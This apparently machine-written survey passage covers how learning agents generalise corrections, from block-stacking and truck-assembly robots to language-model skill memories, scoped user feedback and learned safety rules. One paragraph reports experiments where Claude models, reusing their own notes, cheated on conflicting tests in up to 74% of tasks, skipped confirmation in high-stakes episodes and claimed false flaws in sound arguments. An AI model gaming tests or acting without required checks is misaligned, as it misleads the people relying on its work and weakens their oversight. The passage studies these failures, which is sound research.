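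Suppose the rule is that every red block must sit on a blue one, and the blocks come in ten colours, so nine colours are wrong under a red block. If the agent puts red on yellow, a plain "no" rules out only yellow, while a correction that states the rule rules out all nine.

But the sentence has two possible meanings, and the agent has to choose between them. If the teacher points at the tower, the top two blocks must already break the rule, which leaves these cases:

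| What the teacher means | Block just placed | Block beneath it |
|---|---|---|
| Every red block must sit on a blue one | red | not blue |
| Every blue block must have a red one on top | not red | blue |

*Interactive Task Learning via Embodied Corrective Feedback* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2020) describes a later version of the system, in which the agent weighs the two meanings by how well they fit its estimates of the blocks' colours. Suppose it estimates an 80% probability that the block it just placed is red and a 30% probability that the one beneath is blue, and that both rules were equally likely beforehand. The first meaning then has a weight of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and the second 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The teacher's correction rules out every other combination, so the first meaning has a probability of 0.56/0.62, or about 90%. The agent adds that rule to its goal. It also raises its probability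 that the top block is red to about 90%, and stores the block's colour as another example of "red".

An agent that has never heard either colour word assigns each meaning a probability of 50%. Whenever neither meaning passes 70%, the agent asks a question such as "Is the block I just placed red?" A "yes" means the first rule was broken and the lower block is not blue, while a "no" means the second rule was broken and the lower block is blue.

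Some mistakes aren't visible in the tower. If the agent puts a yellow block on the last available blue one, a red block still on the table can no longer be placed. The teacher then says the same sentence but points at the red block, and the agent applies a similar pair of cases.

### Learning with and without the words

Appelgren and Lascarides compared this agent with one that used only the "no" and the pointing, to find out what the words contributed. The second agent learned rules such as "don't put blocks coloured like this one on blocks coloured like that one". When the teacher pointed at a stranded block, it formed two candidate rules and broke one of them to see whether the teacher objected. A third agent avoided repeating a corrected move within a problem but carried nothing over to the next problem.

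Each agent faced 50 sets of hidden rules, with 50 building problems for each set. Some sets also limited how many blocks of one colour a tower could contain. The table gives the average number of mistakes over 50 problems.

| Hidden rules | No lasting learning | "No" and pointing | Words as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour limit and one stacking rule | 200.4 | 75.1 | 15.1 |
| Two stacking rules | 241.8 | 100.0 | 25.7 |
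| Three stacking rules | 288 | 126 | 38 |

Using the words in the corrections cut the agent's mistakes by 70% to 80%, even though it had to learn what they meant as it went. The words also made the result easier to check. In a 2019 test with a single true rule, the agent that used the words learned exactly that rule, while the agent that ignored them learned 25 rules about unnamed colours, such as "C15".

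Having to learn the words reduces the benefit of using them, most of all when the agent can't reuse them. In one of Appelgren and Lascarides's 2019 tests, three rules all mentioned red and needed only four colour words in total, and the agent that used the words was far ahead. In another, the three rules shared no colours and needed six words, and that agent's lead was much smaller.

The agent also cannot always compute everything that a sentence implies. "You can only have three red blocks in a tower" implies that the block just placed is red and that three of those below it are too. With two rules of this kind, agents that tried to work out which other blocks were red averaged 7.7 mistakes, compared with 11.7 for agents that considered only the top block. A harder inference, which involved counting the colours of all the blocks left on the table, repeatedly ran out of memory.

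These results come from favourable conditions. The teacher was a program that never made a mistake and always gave its corrections immediately, and the researchers had specified by hand which rules each sentence could mean.

### Storing a case or storing a rule

A teacher can also correct a choice by saying "use this one instead of that one", which leaves the agent to decide how far the correction applies. *Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints* (Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, 2026) compares corrections of this kind with ones that state a rule. The agent is a simulated robot that builds toy trucks from 22 types of part. Many wrong parts fit together physically but break a convention, such as "a missile truck has a green fender". The agent starts without knowing the parts, the trucks or the conventions.

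They tested four agents:

- The first had no shared words for parts, but stored individual corrections.
- The second learned the names of parts and stored no corrections about conventions.
- The third learned the names and also stored individual corrections.
- The fourth learned the names and received the broken convention as a general rule.

Suppose an agent puts a yellow cabin on a dump truck, and the teacher hands it a red cabin of the same type. The third agent stores something like "when building a dump truck, don't use a yellow cabin of this type if a red one is available". This rule doesn't cover a yellow fender, or a yellow cabin when the alternative is green. The teacher tells the fourth agent that no coloured part of a dump truck may be yellow. Since 13 of the 22 part types come in colours, that sentence covers 13 kinds of yellow part, whatever other parts are available.

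Each agent worked through 30 series of 40 building tasks. The agent without shared words made by far the most errors. The agent that stored individual corrections did not reliably do better than the one that learned only names, but the agent that received general rules made consistently fewer errors than both. All three agents that knew the names recognised parts about equally well, so the rules helped the agent choose parts rather than recognise them.

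Each stored correction was as narrow as possible, and the agent never looked for what the corrections had in common. A version-space learner or STAND would have tried to generalise from them. The experiment shows that memorised cases are a poor substitute for a rule, but it doesn't show how many cases a learner that generalises would need to do as well without one. Some conventions would be hard to learn from such cases even for a learner that generalises. One requires all the fenders at the front of a truck to match, and a correction that records one bad part and one good one doesn't capture a relation between fenders. Park and colleagues suggest generalising from stored cases as future work.

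### Experts who recognise a reason but can't write it

The teachers in the tower and truck experiments always had the right rule ready to state, but people often don't, as Weitekamp and colleagues noted when explaining why preconditions are so hard to teach. Disciple, a family of systems that Gheorghe Tecuci and others have developed since the 1980s, partly avoids this difficulty by having the agent suggest reasons for the expert to choose from.

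*User-Agent Interactions in Mixed-Initiative Learning* (Marcu, Boicu and Tecuci, 2001) describes a version that plans how a military unit can get past a destroyed bridge. The agent proposes a step, and the expert accepts or rejects it. The agent then widens or narrows the rule behind the step. If the agent has no acceptable proposal, the expert supplies a step and the agent learns a new rule from it.

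In their example, the expert chooses to install a fixed military bridge and explains in ordinary English that it can carry enough weight and that the gap is only 12 metres wide. The agent can't understand this, so it searches its own database for relations that might explain the choice, guided by explanations from similar rules. The expert then selects the three correct ones: the bridge can carry 70 tonnes, which is more than the 20 tonnes of the unit's heaviest wheeled vehicles; it is also more than the 40 tonnes of the heaviest tracked vehicles; and the bridge can span the 12-metre gap.

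The agent turns these relations into conditions. The narrowest version of the new rule covers only this unit at this site, with a gap of exactly 12 metres. The widest version covers any military unit and any gap up to 100 metres, but only if the bridge can span the gap and carry the vehicles. Without the selected explanations, a rule learned from this one example would let the agent propose a 17-metre bridge for a 50-metre gap.

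In *Rapid Development of a High Performance Knowledge Base for Course of Action*, Tecuci, Boicu and colleagues explain that they don't ask experts to write such conditions because experts would have to learn the agent's formal syntax and the names of many hundreds of objects and features. Experts can, however, point to an object that matters and recognise a correct explanation.

When an expert rejects a step, Disciple looks for an explanation of why it was wrong and, if it finds one, adds it as a further condition. If the agent's vocabulary has no feature that separates the rejected case from the accepted ones, the agent keeps the case as an exception. Accumulating exceptions suggest that the vocabulary is incomplete. Explaining failures was harder to support than explaining successes. *Some Research Issues for KB Refinement* lists helping experts to explain negative examples and turning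 those explanations into suitable negated conditions among the open problems in this line of work.

The first system in the family, *DISCIPLE-1*, designed ways to manufacture loudspeakers. Kodratoff and Tecuci (1987) made the unusual argument that over-generalisation is "useful and necessary" when a user is there to answer questions. A rule that is too wide generates new examples, and the user's verdicts on them supply knowledge that the system lacked. This argument depends on the agent showing its examples to the user before acting on them.

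### Explaining while demonstrating

Language models now let teachers give reasons in their own words. In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, Kim, He and colleagues (2025) had 20 competitive soccer players, none of them programmers, teach tactics to a computer. Each player wore a headset that showed virtual teammates and opponents on a real lawn, and acted out a tactic twice while explaining it aloud. A vision-language model turned the recordings into a program made up of actions and the conditions for moving between them.

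The players could inspect the program in two ways without reading code. A diagram showed the actions as boxes and the conditions as arrows, and a player could select a faulty part and say what was wrong with it. A virtual player also carried out the tactic while explaining each step. The human player could pause it, mark a place on the field and give a spoken correction. The model then revised the program.

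Before any corrections, the programs averaged 70% for correct behaviour when the players marked them against a set list of requirements. They contained 77% of the boxes and arrows in the players' own diagrams of their tactics. The quality of the teaching varied a lot. Of the ten players whose programs scored above 80% on one of these measures, nine had stated the purpose of their actions and seven had described what to do if things turned out differently. Among the other players, three had given no reasons and four had considered only one outcome.

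Most players had time for only one round of corrections. The match with their diagrams improved by 16.7% on average (p = 0.03). Correct behaviour improved by 6.9%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.10). Eighteen of the 20 players said the system was easy to correct, yet seven saw no improvement on either measure. In four of those seven cases, the program got stuck waiting for a condition that never became true, and the system didn't tell the player which condition it was. Since every player narrated, we can't tell from the study how much the stated reasons added to the demonstrations.

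### When the stated reason is itself faulty

A stated reason acts as a rule, and that rule can be too broad or too narrow. Suppose the teacher sees the agent multiply when given 1/9 + 1/3 and says "don't multiply when the denominators are different", since different denominators are why a pupil has to convert. An agent that applied this rule everywhere would stop multiplying in 256 of the 512 combinations of features in which multiplying is right. If the agent had stored the demonstration 4/5 × 8/3, it could notice the conflict, because the expert multiplied there with different denominators. If its only demonstration were 5/7 × 3/7, where the denominators match, it would have no evidence against the rule.

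The most accurate reason may be the hardest for a robot to use. The owner of the household robot could say that the red-handled knife doesn't go in the dishwasher "because it rusts". This is true, but a robot that can't tell what rusts can't apply it. "Because it has a red handle" is easy to apply, but the robot would then keep a red plastic spatula out of the dishwasher and put in a black-handled knife that rusts.

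Ambiguity is easier to deal with, because the agent can ask a question or the teacher can refer back to an earlier correction. Appelgren and Lascarides tested the phrase "that is wrong for the same reason" on towers where both meanings of the red-and-blue sentence were true rules. The agent initially made a strong assumption that at most one of them held, so it misread some corrections. Linking corrections to each other helped overcome this, and average mistakes fell from 17.7 to 11.8.

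A true but incomplete reason can teach the agent something false. Suppose a tower may contain only one red block, and every blue block must have a red one on top. If the agent puts a blue block on a tower that already contains a red one, it hasn't broken either rule yet, but it can no longer satisfy both. If the teacher then mentions only the limit on red blocks, the agent will conclude that the block it just placed is red. The simulated teacher avoids this by stating both rules whenever a mistake depends on both.

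Human teachers are less thorough. One of the soccer players demonstrated moving to the side of the field while staying close to the teammate with the ball, and told the system to "move around here" to lure an opponent away. The player didn't say to stay close, and the model kept only the instruction to move to the side, so the program could send the player far from the teammate. Another player ended a correction with "Okay, we can stop here", and the model took this as part of the tactic and cut the program short.

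Later versions of Disciple prompt experts for further explanations, because people leave out details that they take for granted. Kim and colleagues had no such check and say that their system takes instructions at face value. The tower agent asks questions when it can't decide between meanings that it has already considered. Those meanings don't include conditions that the teacher never mentioned, so its questions wouldn't have uncovered the missing details either.

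## Language-model agents that reuse rules and skills in the wrong place

The soccer players' corrections changed a program that the computer ran. Many language-model agents learn more loosely, by keeping notes. After finishing a task, the model writes a short text about what worked, often called a *skill*, with a goal, steps and the tools to use. When a new task arrives, software finds the most similar stored skills and adds them to the model's prompt. The model doesn't need retraining, and a person can read or delete any skill.

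Resemblance here usually means similarity of meaning. A network turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. The search then picks the skills whose numbers are closest to those of the task. A skill for emptying a folder would match both "delete the old log files" and "delete the old client files". Its precondition may hold only for the log files, but the score doesn't measure that. Chernova and Veloso's distance check had the same trouble with 1/9 + 1/3, which was close to a multiplication problem in most of its features.

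Including a rule's scope in the search helps a little. *RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) translates each stored rule and each task into a few fixed fields, such as the subject and the category of tool. The search discards tool rules whose scope doesn't match the available tools, then ranks the rest by similarity to the task. Agents using this search scored 31.1% and 56.6% on two tests of tool use, compared with 29.4% and 54.1% when the search compared only the rules' wording. However, a rule for the right category of tool may still not apply to the task.

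### How past successes can strengthen a wrong choice

A skill retrieved in the wrong situation can do more harm than no skill at all. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Not to Imitate*, studied moments when the retrieved skills resembled the task but called for the wrong tool. Before a language model produces a token, it computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token it could produce. Lin and colleagues read these scores at the first token of the tool's name and calculated a *wrong-tool margin*:

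**margin = highest logit for a similar but wrong tool − highest logit for the right tool or for using no tool**

A positive margin means the model favours a wrong tool. Each extra point multiplies that tool's odds by about 2.7.

| What the prompt contained | Wrong-tool margin |
|---|---|
| No skills | 7.31 |
| Two skills drawn from successful runs | 10.71 |
| Two skills, padded with irrelevant text | 6.60 |
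| Two skills, padded with more procedural text | 5.14 |
| Two skills with boundaries | 2.26 |

The two ordinary skills raised the margin by 3.4 points, which multiplied the odds of choosing the wrong tool by about 30. The skills in the last row also specified when to use them, what signs of risk to look for, which actions to avoid and how to recover from a failure.

The padded versions were as long as the skills with boundaries. Padding with procedural text produced about two thirds of the drop in the margin from 10.71 to 2.26, so much of the improvement doesn't depend on the boundaries' content. Even with boundaries, the margin still favoured the wrong tool by nearly 10 to 1.

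Lin and colleagues also examined the model's attention, the weights that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. They divided the attention per token of boundary text by the attention per token of the procedure. This ratio was 0.15 when the skill applied, 1.23 when it didn't, and 1.81 after something had gone wrong, so the model attended to the warnings in the boundary text mostly when they were relevant.

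Lin and colleagues tested whether this attention affected the choice of tool by blocking the model's access to the boundary text when it chose, leaving the prompt unchanged. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this raised the margin by 3.45. Blocking the procedure, or a random stretch of text of the same length, did not. They say the block restored 69.4% of the difference between the two kinds of skill, but 3.45 is only about 41% of the gap between the margins in the table. In the larger Qwen3-14B, the same block raised the margin by only 0.27.

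The next table gives success rates on complete tasks. BFCL has 800 tests of choosing and calling functions, and AppWorld has 168 longer tasks in simulated apps.

| Test and model | No skills | Skills from successes | Skills with boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, Qwen3-8B | 34.13% | 33.88% | 38.88% |
| BFCL, Qwen3-14B | 39.88% | 37.38% | 42.50% |
| BFCL, Qwen3-32B | 43.50% | 46.75% | 46.88% |
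| BFCL, Qwen3.5-397B | 52.00% | 53.38% | 53.75% |
| AppWorld, Qwen3-8B | 29.76% | 33.33% | 36.31% |
| AppWorld, Qwen3-14B | 33.33% | 46.43% | 57.14% |
| AppWorld, Qwen3-32B | 62.50% | 66.07% | 76.19% |
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-397B | 35.12% | 52.98% | 54.76% |

Skills with boundaries did best in every comparison, but sometimes by very little. With Qwen3-32B, they led ordinary skills by one test out of 800 on BFCL. With the largest model, they led by three tests on BFCL and three tasks on AppWorld. Lin and colleagues report a gain of up to 23.8 percentage points on AppWorld, which is the gain for Qwen3-14B over using no skills. The gain over ordinary skills was 10.7 points.

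Ordinary skills lowered the overall score only for the two smaller models on BFCL. Elsewhere they helped, presumably because most of the retrieved skills did apply. Describing when a skill applied, without adding warnings, did not reliably improve the score. Qwen3-32B scored 60.12% on AppWorld with skills of that kind, lower than it scored with no skills.

The warnings come from failed runs, not from human feedback. When the records contain a failed run similar to a successful one, a language model compares the two and writes down what to watch for. It can't learn this way from a mistake that looks like a success, such as loading the red-handled knife into the dishwasher.

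### User corrections that spread to other contexts

A person could point out the mistake with the knife, but a language model may also apply the correction too widely. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, give the example of a user who says "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." When they put such feedback in a model's prompt, the model often followed it in unrelated conversations, even though the prompt said to apply it only where relevant.

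Their method, C3PO, turns one sentence of feedback into a set of training examples. Suppose the user wants only code, with no explanation, in reply to specific Python coding questions. GPT-4 helps to assemble three kinds of prompt:

- *In scope*, such as a request to write a queue class in Python.
- *Near scope*, such as a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.
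- *Out of scope*, such as a question about the Haitian revolution, taken from an existing collection.

For the in-scope prompts, the model revises its original answers to follow the feedback and learns in training to prefer the revisions. For the other prompts, it learns to keep its original answers. The near-scope prompts serve the same purpose as Winston's near misses, but a language model generates them.

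Stephan and colleagues tested 100 pieces of feedback on Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. The first score below measures how much better the answers followed the feedback where it applied, up to a maximum of 1. The second measures how much the answers changed where it didn't apply, so 0 is ideal.

| Method | Follows feedback in scope | Changes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
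| The same, after reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Training on in-scope prompts only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

C3PO lost about a sixth of the benefit but removed about 70% of the spillover. Training only on in-scope prompts caused the most spillover, as one would expect of a learner given only positive examples.

C3PO teaches the scope that GPT-4 guesses from a single sentence of feedback. If a user would also dislike emojis in emails to clients, GPT-4 might still list those emails as near scope, and C3PO would then train the model to keep the emojis in. GPT-4 also wrote half of the feedback and graded most of the answers, so the scores partly reflect its own judgement of where each correction applies.

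Newer models still over-generalise. Liang and colleagues had Claude models write notes after a user waived confirmation for a small coding chore. Scored against a rubric, 93% of the 599 notes were broader than what the user had said, and the average note was about two levels too broad on a five-level scale. Better notes would not fully solve this, because a model can also over-generalise when it reads. Given only raw transcripts, which preserve all of the original context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 still acted without the necessary check in 10% to 60% of high-stakes episodes.

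In another experiment by Liang and colleagues, the agent over-generalised from its own correct work. In ten sessions, it found correct code with an outdated test and updated the test. None of these sessions paired a correct test with incorrect code. The agent's notes often recorded a procedure such as "when a test disagrees, update the test". The researchers then gave it programming tasks whose tests conflicted with the specification, so it could pass only by cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 74% of these tasks with its notes and 29% without them, while Claude Fable 5 was barely affected.

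Opus 4.7 over-applied complaints about feedback in a similar way. Some simulated users said they were frustrated that reviewers had reassured them instead of correcting their mistakes. With notes from those conversations, the model claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, compared with about 1% without the notes.

An agent with memory can also apply a preference to the wrong people, or store one that nobody expressed. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) includes cases where an agent applies one user's preference to other people or to a shared decision. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant suggests audiobooks read by their authors, and the memory system records this as the user's preference although the user never accepted the suggestion. *HabitusMem* (2026) argues that a memory that records only what a user said or did can't distinguish an instruction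 for one context from a standing preference.

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to settle the scope of a correction before storing it. Their system, designed for coding agents and similar assistants, extracts the requested behaviour along with its scope, conditions and exceptions. It doesn't store instructions meant for one task, and it keeps a rule inactive if the scope remains unclear. Where possible, it also prepares an automatic check that the agent has followed the rule. To test the check, it generates examples where the agent follows the rule, where the agent breaks it, and where the rule doesn't apply. A separate call to a language model labels these examples without seeing the intended labels. The system uses the check only if the two sets of labels match and the check gives the right result on every example.

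In a test with six models and 29 preferences taken from real coding sessions, agents followed 31.6% of the preferences with no memory, 55.0% with all the rules in their prompt, and 70.1% with the system's scoped rules and checks. However, every preference applied to its task, so an agent that followed every rule everywhere would have scored 100%. The result shows that the system helps agents remember corrections, but it is weaker evidence that the system stops them from applying corrections too widely. In the longer tests with simulated users, whose preferences had conditions and exceptions, the system reduced violations in all six comparisons and left task performance roughly unchanged.

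### Turning safety labels into exceptions

Corrections can also refine a rule that is already in use. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from safety rules that experts wrote to block dangerous actions by agents. As the agent works, users label its actions safe or unsafe, for example by approving or rejecting a command. When a label conflicts with the rules, the run becomes a counterexample. The rules are too broad if they blocked a safe run and too narrow if they allowed an unsafe one.

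Suppose the only rule is "block destructive commands", and four runs have labels:

- Deleting a temporary download is safe, but the rule blocks it.
- Deleting a cached image, also a temporary file, is safe, but the rule blocks it.
- Deleting the user's security keys is unsafe, and the rule blocks it.
- Deleting a folder of documents with a function called `rmtree` is unsafe, but the rule misses it because its list of destructive commands doesn't include that function.

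AutoSpec has a library of 16 to 24 properties for each kind of work, such as "the file is temporary". It uses inductive logic programming, the method behind the block-tower rules, to find the few properties that best separate the missed dangers from the false alarms. Both false alarms here involve temporary files, so AutoSpec tries adding an exception to get "block destructive commands unless the file is temporary". To catch the missed danger, it adds the alternative "or block any command that uses `rmtree`". It can also add a condition to a rule or drop one. It scores each candidate rule on all the labelled runs and keeps the best.

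Ma and colleagues use almost the same example, and the finished rule still over-generalises. The exception for temporary files applies only to the first half of the rule, so the rule would block someone who used `rmtree` to clear a temporary folder. AutoSpec would need another false alarm to learn the same exception for `rmtree`.

The system was tested on 291 recorded runs, 191 of agents running code and 100 of simulated household robots. Performance was measured by F1 score, which combines the share of blocked runs that were unsafe with the share of unsafe runs that the rules blocked. The score rose from 0.70 with the experts' rules to 0.98 for code, and from 0.49 to 0.93 for the robots.

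These scores may not come from runs kept separate from those used to refine the rules, although Ma and colleagues say they do. They also report the same two scores, 0.980 and 0.933, as results on the refinement data. The robot results cover all 52 unsafe robot runs in the collection, so none can have been set aside for refinement. In the code results, the scores for the experts' rules imply 38 unsafe runs and those for AutoSpec imply 48, so the two can't have been tested on the same set.

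In a separate experiment with a clearer split between training and test data, AutoSpec learned from 70% of the runs and was tested on the other 30%, where it scored 0.957 for code and 0.842 for the robots. These scores are better estimates of how the rules would do on new runs, although the robot test had only about 30 runs and one in five of its alarms was false. The safe code runs may also have been unusually easy to recognise, because a language model wrote them to resemble the dangerous ones while avoiding the security properties that the rules look for.

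A language model could also write safety rules directly after something goes wrong. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) gave GPT-5 descriptions of risky tasks and had it write rules for recognising and handling accidents. Some rules were too narrow, such as one that covered putting a metal fork in the microwave but no other dangerous objects. Others were too broad, such as "microwave may cause a fire hazard". Xiao and colleagues conclude that people need to check and correct such rules.

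They also tested for false alarms with safe tasks that closely resembled dangerous ones, such as microwaving a potato rather than a fork, and found none in 50 household tasks. But people wrote the rules used in that test, so the result doesn't show how often GPT-5's broader rules would have blocked safe tasks.

### Testing a new rule on cases that already worked

A new rule may fix one task but break another that the agent used to get right. Testers can notice this only if their tests include a task that the rule breaks.

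Gao and colleagues' system compares a failed run with the correct one and has a language model propose an if–then rule, which must improve the result on that task. The system then looks for a short set of rules that corrects as many failures as possible. It tries deleting each rule, or widening it from one tool to a category of tools. Because the system scores these changes only on failed tasks, a wider rule's score doesn't drop if the rule breaks a task that the agent had been getting right.

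The rules helped overall. Llama 3.2, the small model they came from, improved from 26.5% to 31.1% on one of the tests, and from 35.1% to 43.1% on questions involving unfamiliar tools. GPT-4o's score on the first test fell slightly when it used the same rules, from 58.1% to 57.4%, which could be chance. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that rules could over-generalise, and rely on people being able to read, revise or remove them.

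Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, test each change on earlier successes as well. Their agent works with simulated electronic patient records, and a language model proposes changes to its skills after studying its failures. The system tries each change on up to 36 earlier tasks, half of which the agent had failed and half of which it had passed. It first reruns these tasks with the current skills, because the skills may have changed since the agent originally attempted them. It accepts a change only if

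**(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0 and R ≤ R₀**

F is the number of previously failed tasks that the agent now passes, and R is the number of previously passed tasks that it now fails. F₀ and R₀ are the same counts with the current skills. Suppose F₀ is 3 and R₀ is 1. A change that gives F = 8 and R = 1 has a net gain of 5, and the system can accept it. A change that gives F = 12 and R = 3 has a larger net gain, 7, but the system rejects it because it breaks two more previously passed tasks than the current skills do.

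If the best change breaks anything, the language model also tries to narrow the conditions that trigger the skill. The test can therefore catch rules that are too broad and some cases of error recurrence, but only if an affected task is among the 36.

On the MedAgentBench benchmark, the open model gpt-oss-120b improved from 40.6% to 88.8%. On task types it hadn't trained on, it improved from 8.7% to 56.3%. When the system accepted every change untested, the model scored 63.5% with four proposals at a time and 40.1% with one, and the latter is no better than having no skills. When the system tested changes only on previously failed tasks, the model scored 80.2%. Testing on previously passed tasks as well thus seems to have added about 9 points, though results with only the failed tasks varied a lot between training runs.

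The method requires the right answer to every test task, which people who correct an agent in conversation rarely provide. A skill that passes the test may also fail elsewhere. When Moll and colleagues moved finished skills from MedAgentBench to another medical benchmark, the average score there fell from 51.5% to 47.2%, because the agent wrote its tool calls in the old format instead of the one the new benchmark required.
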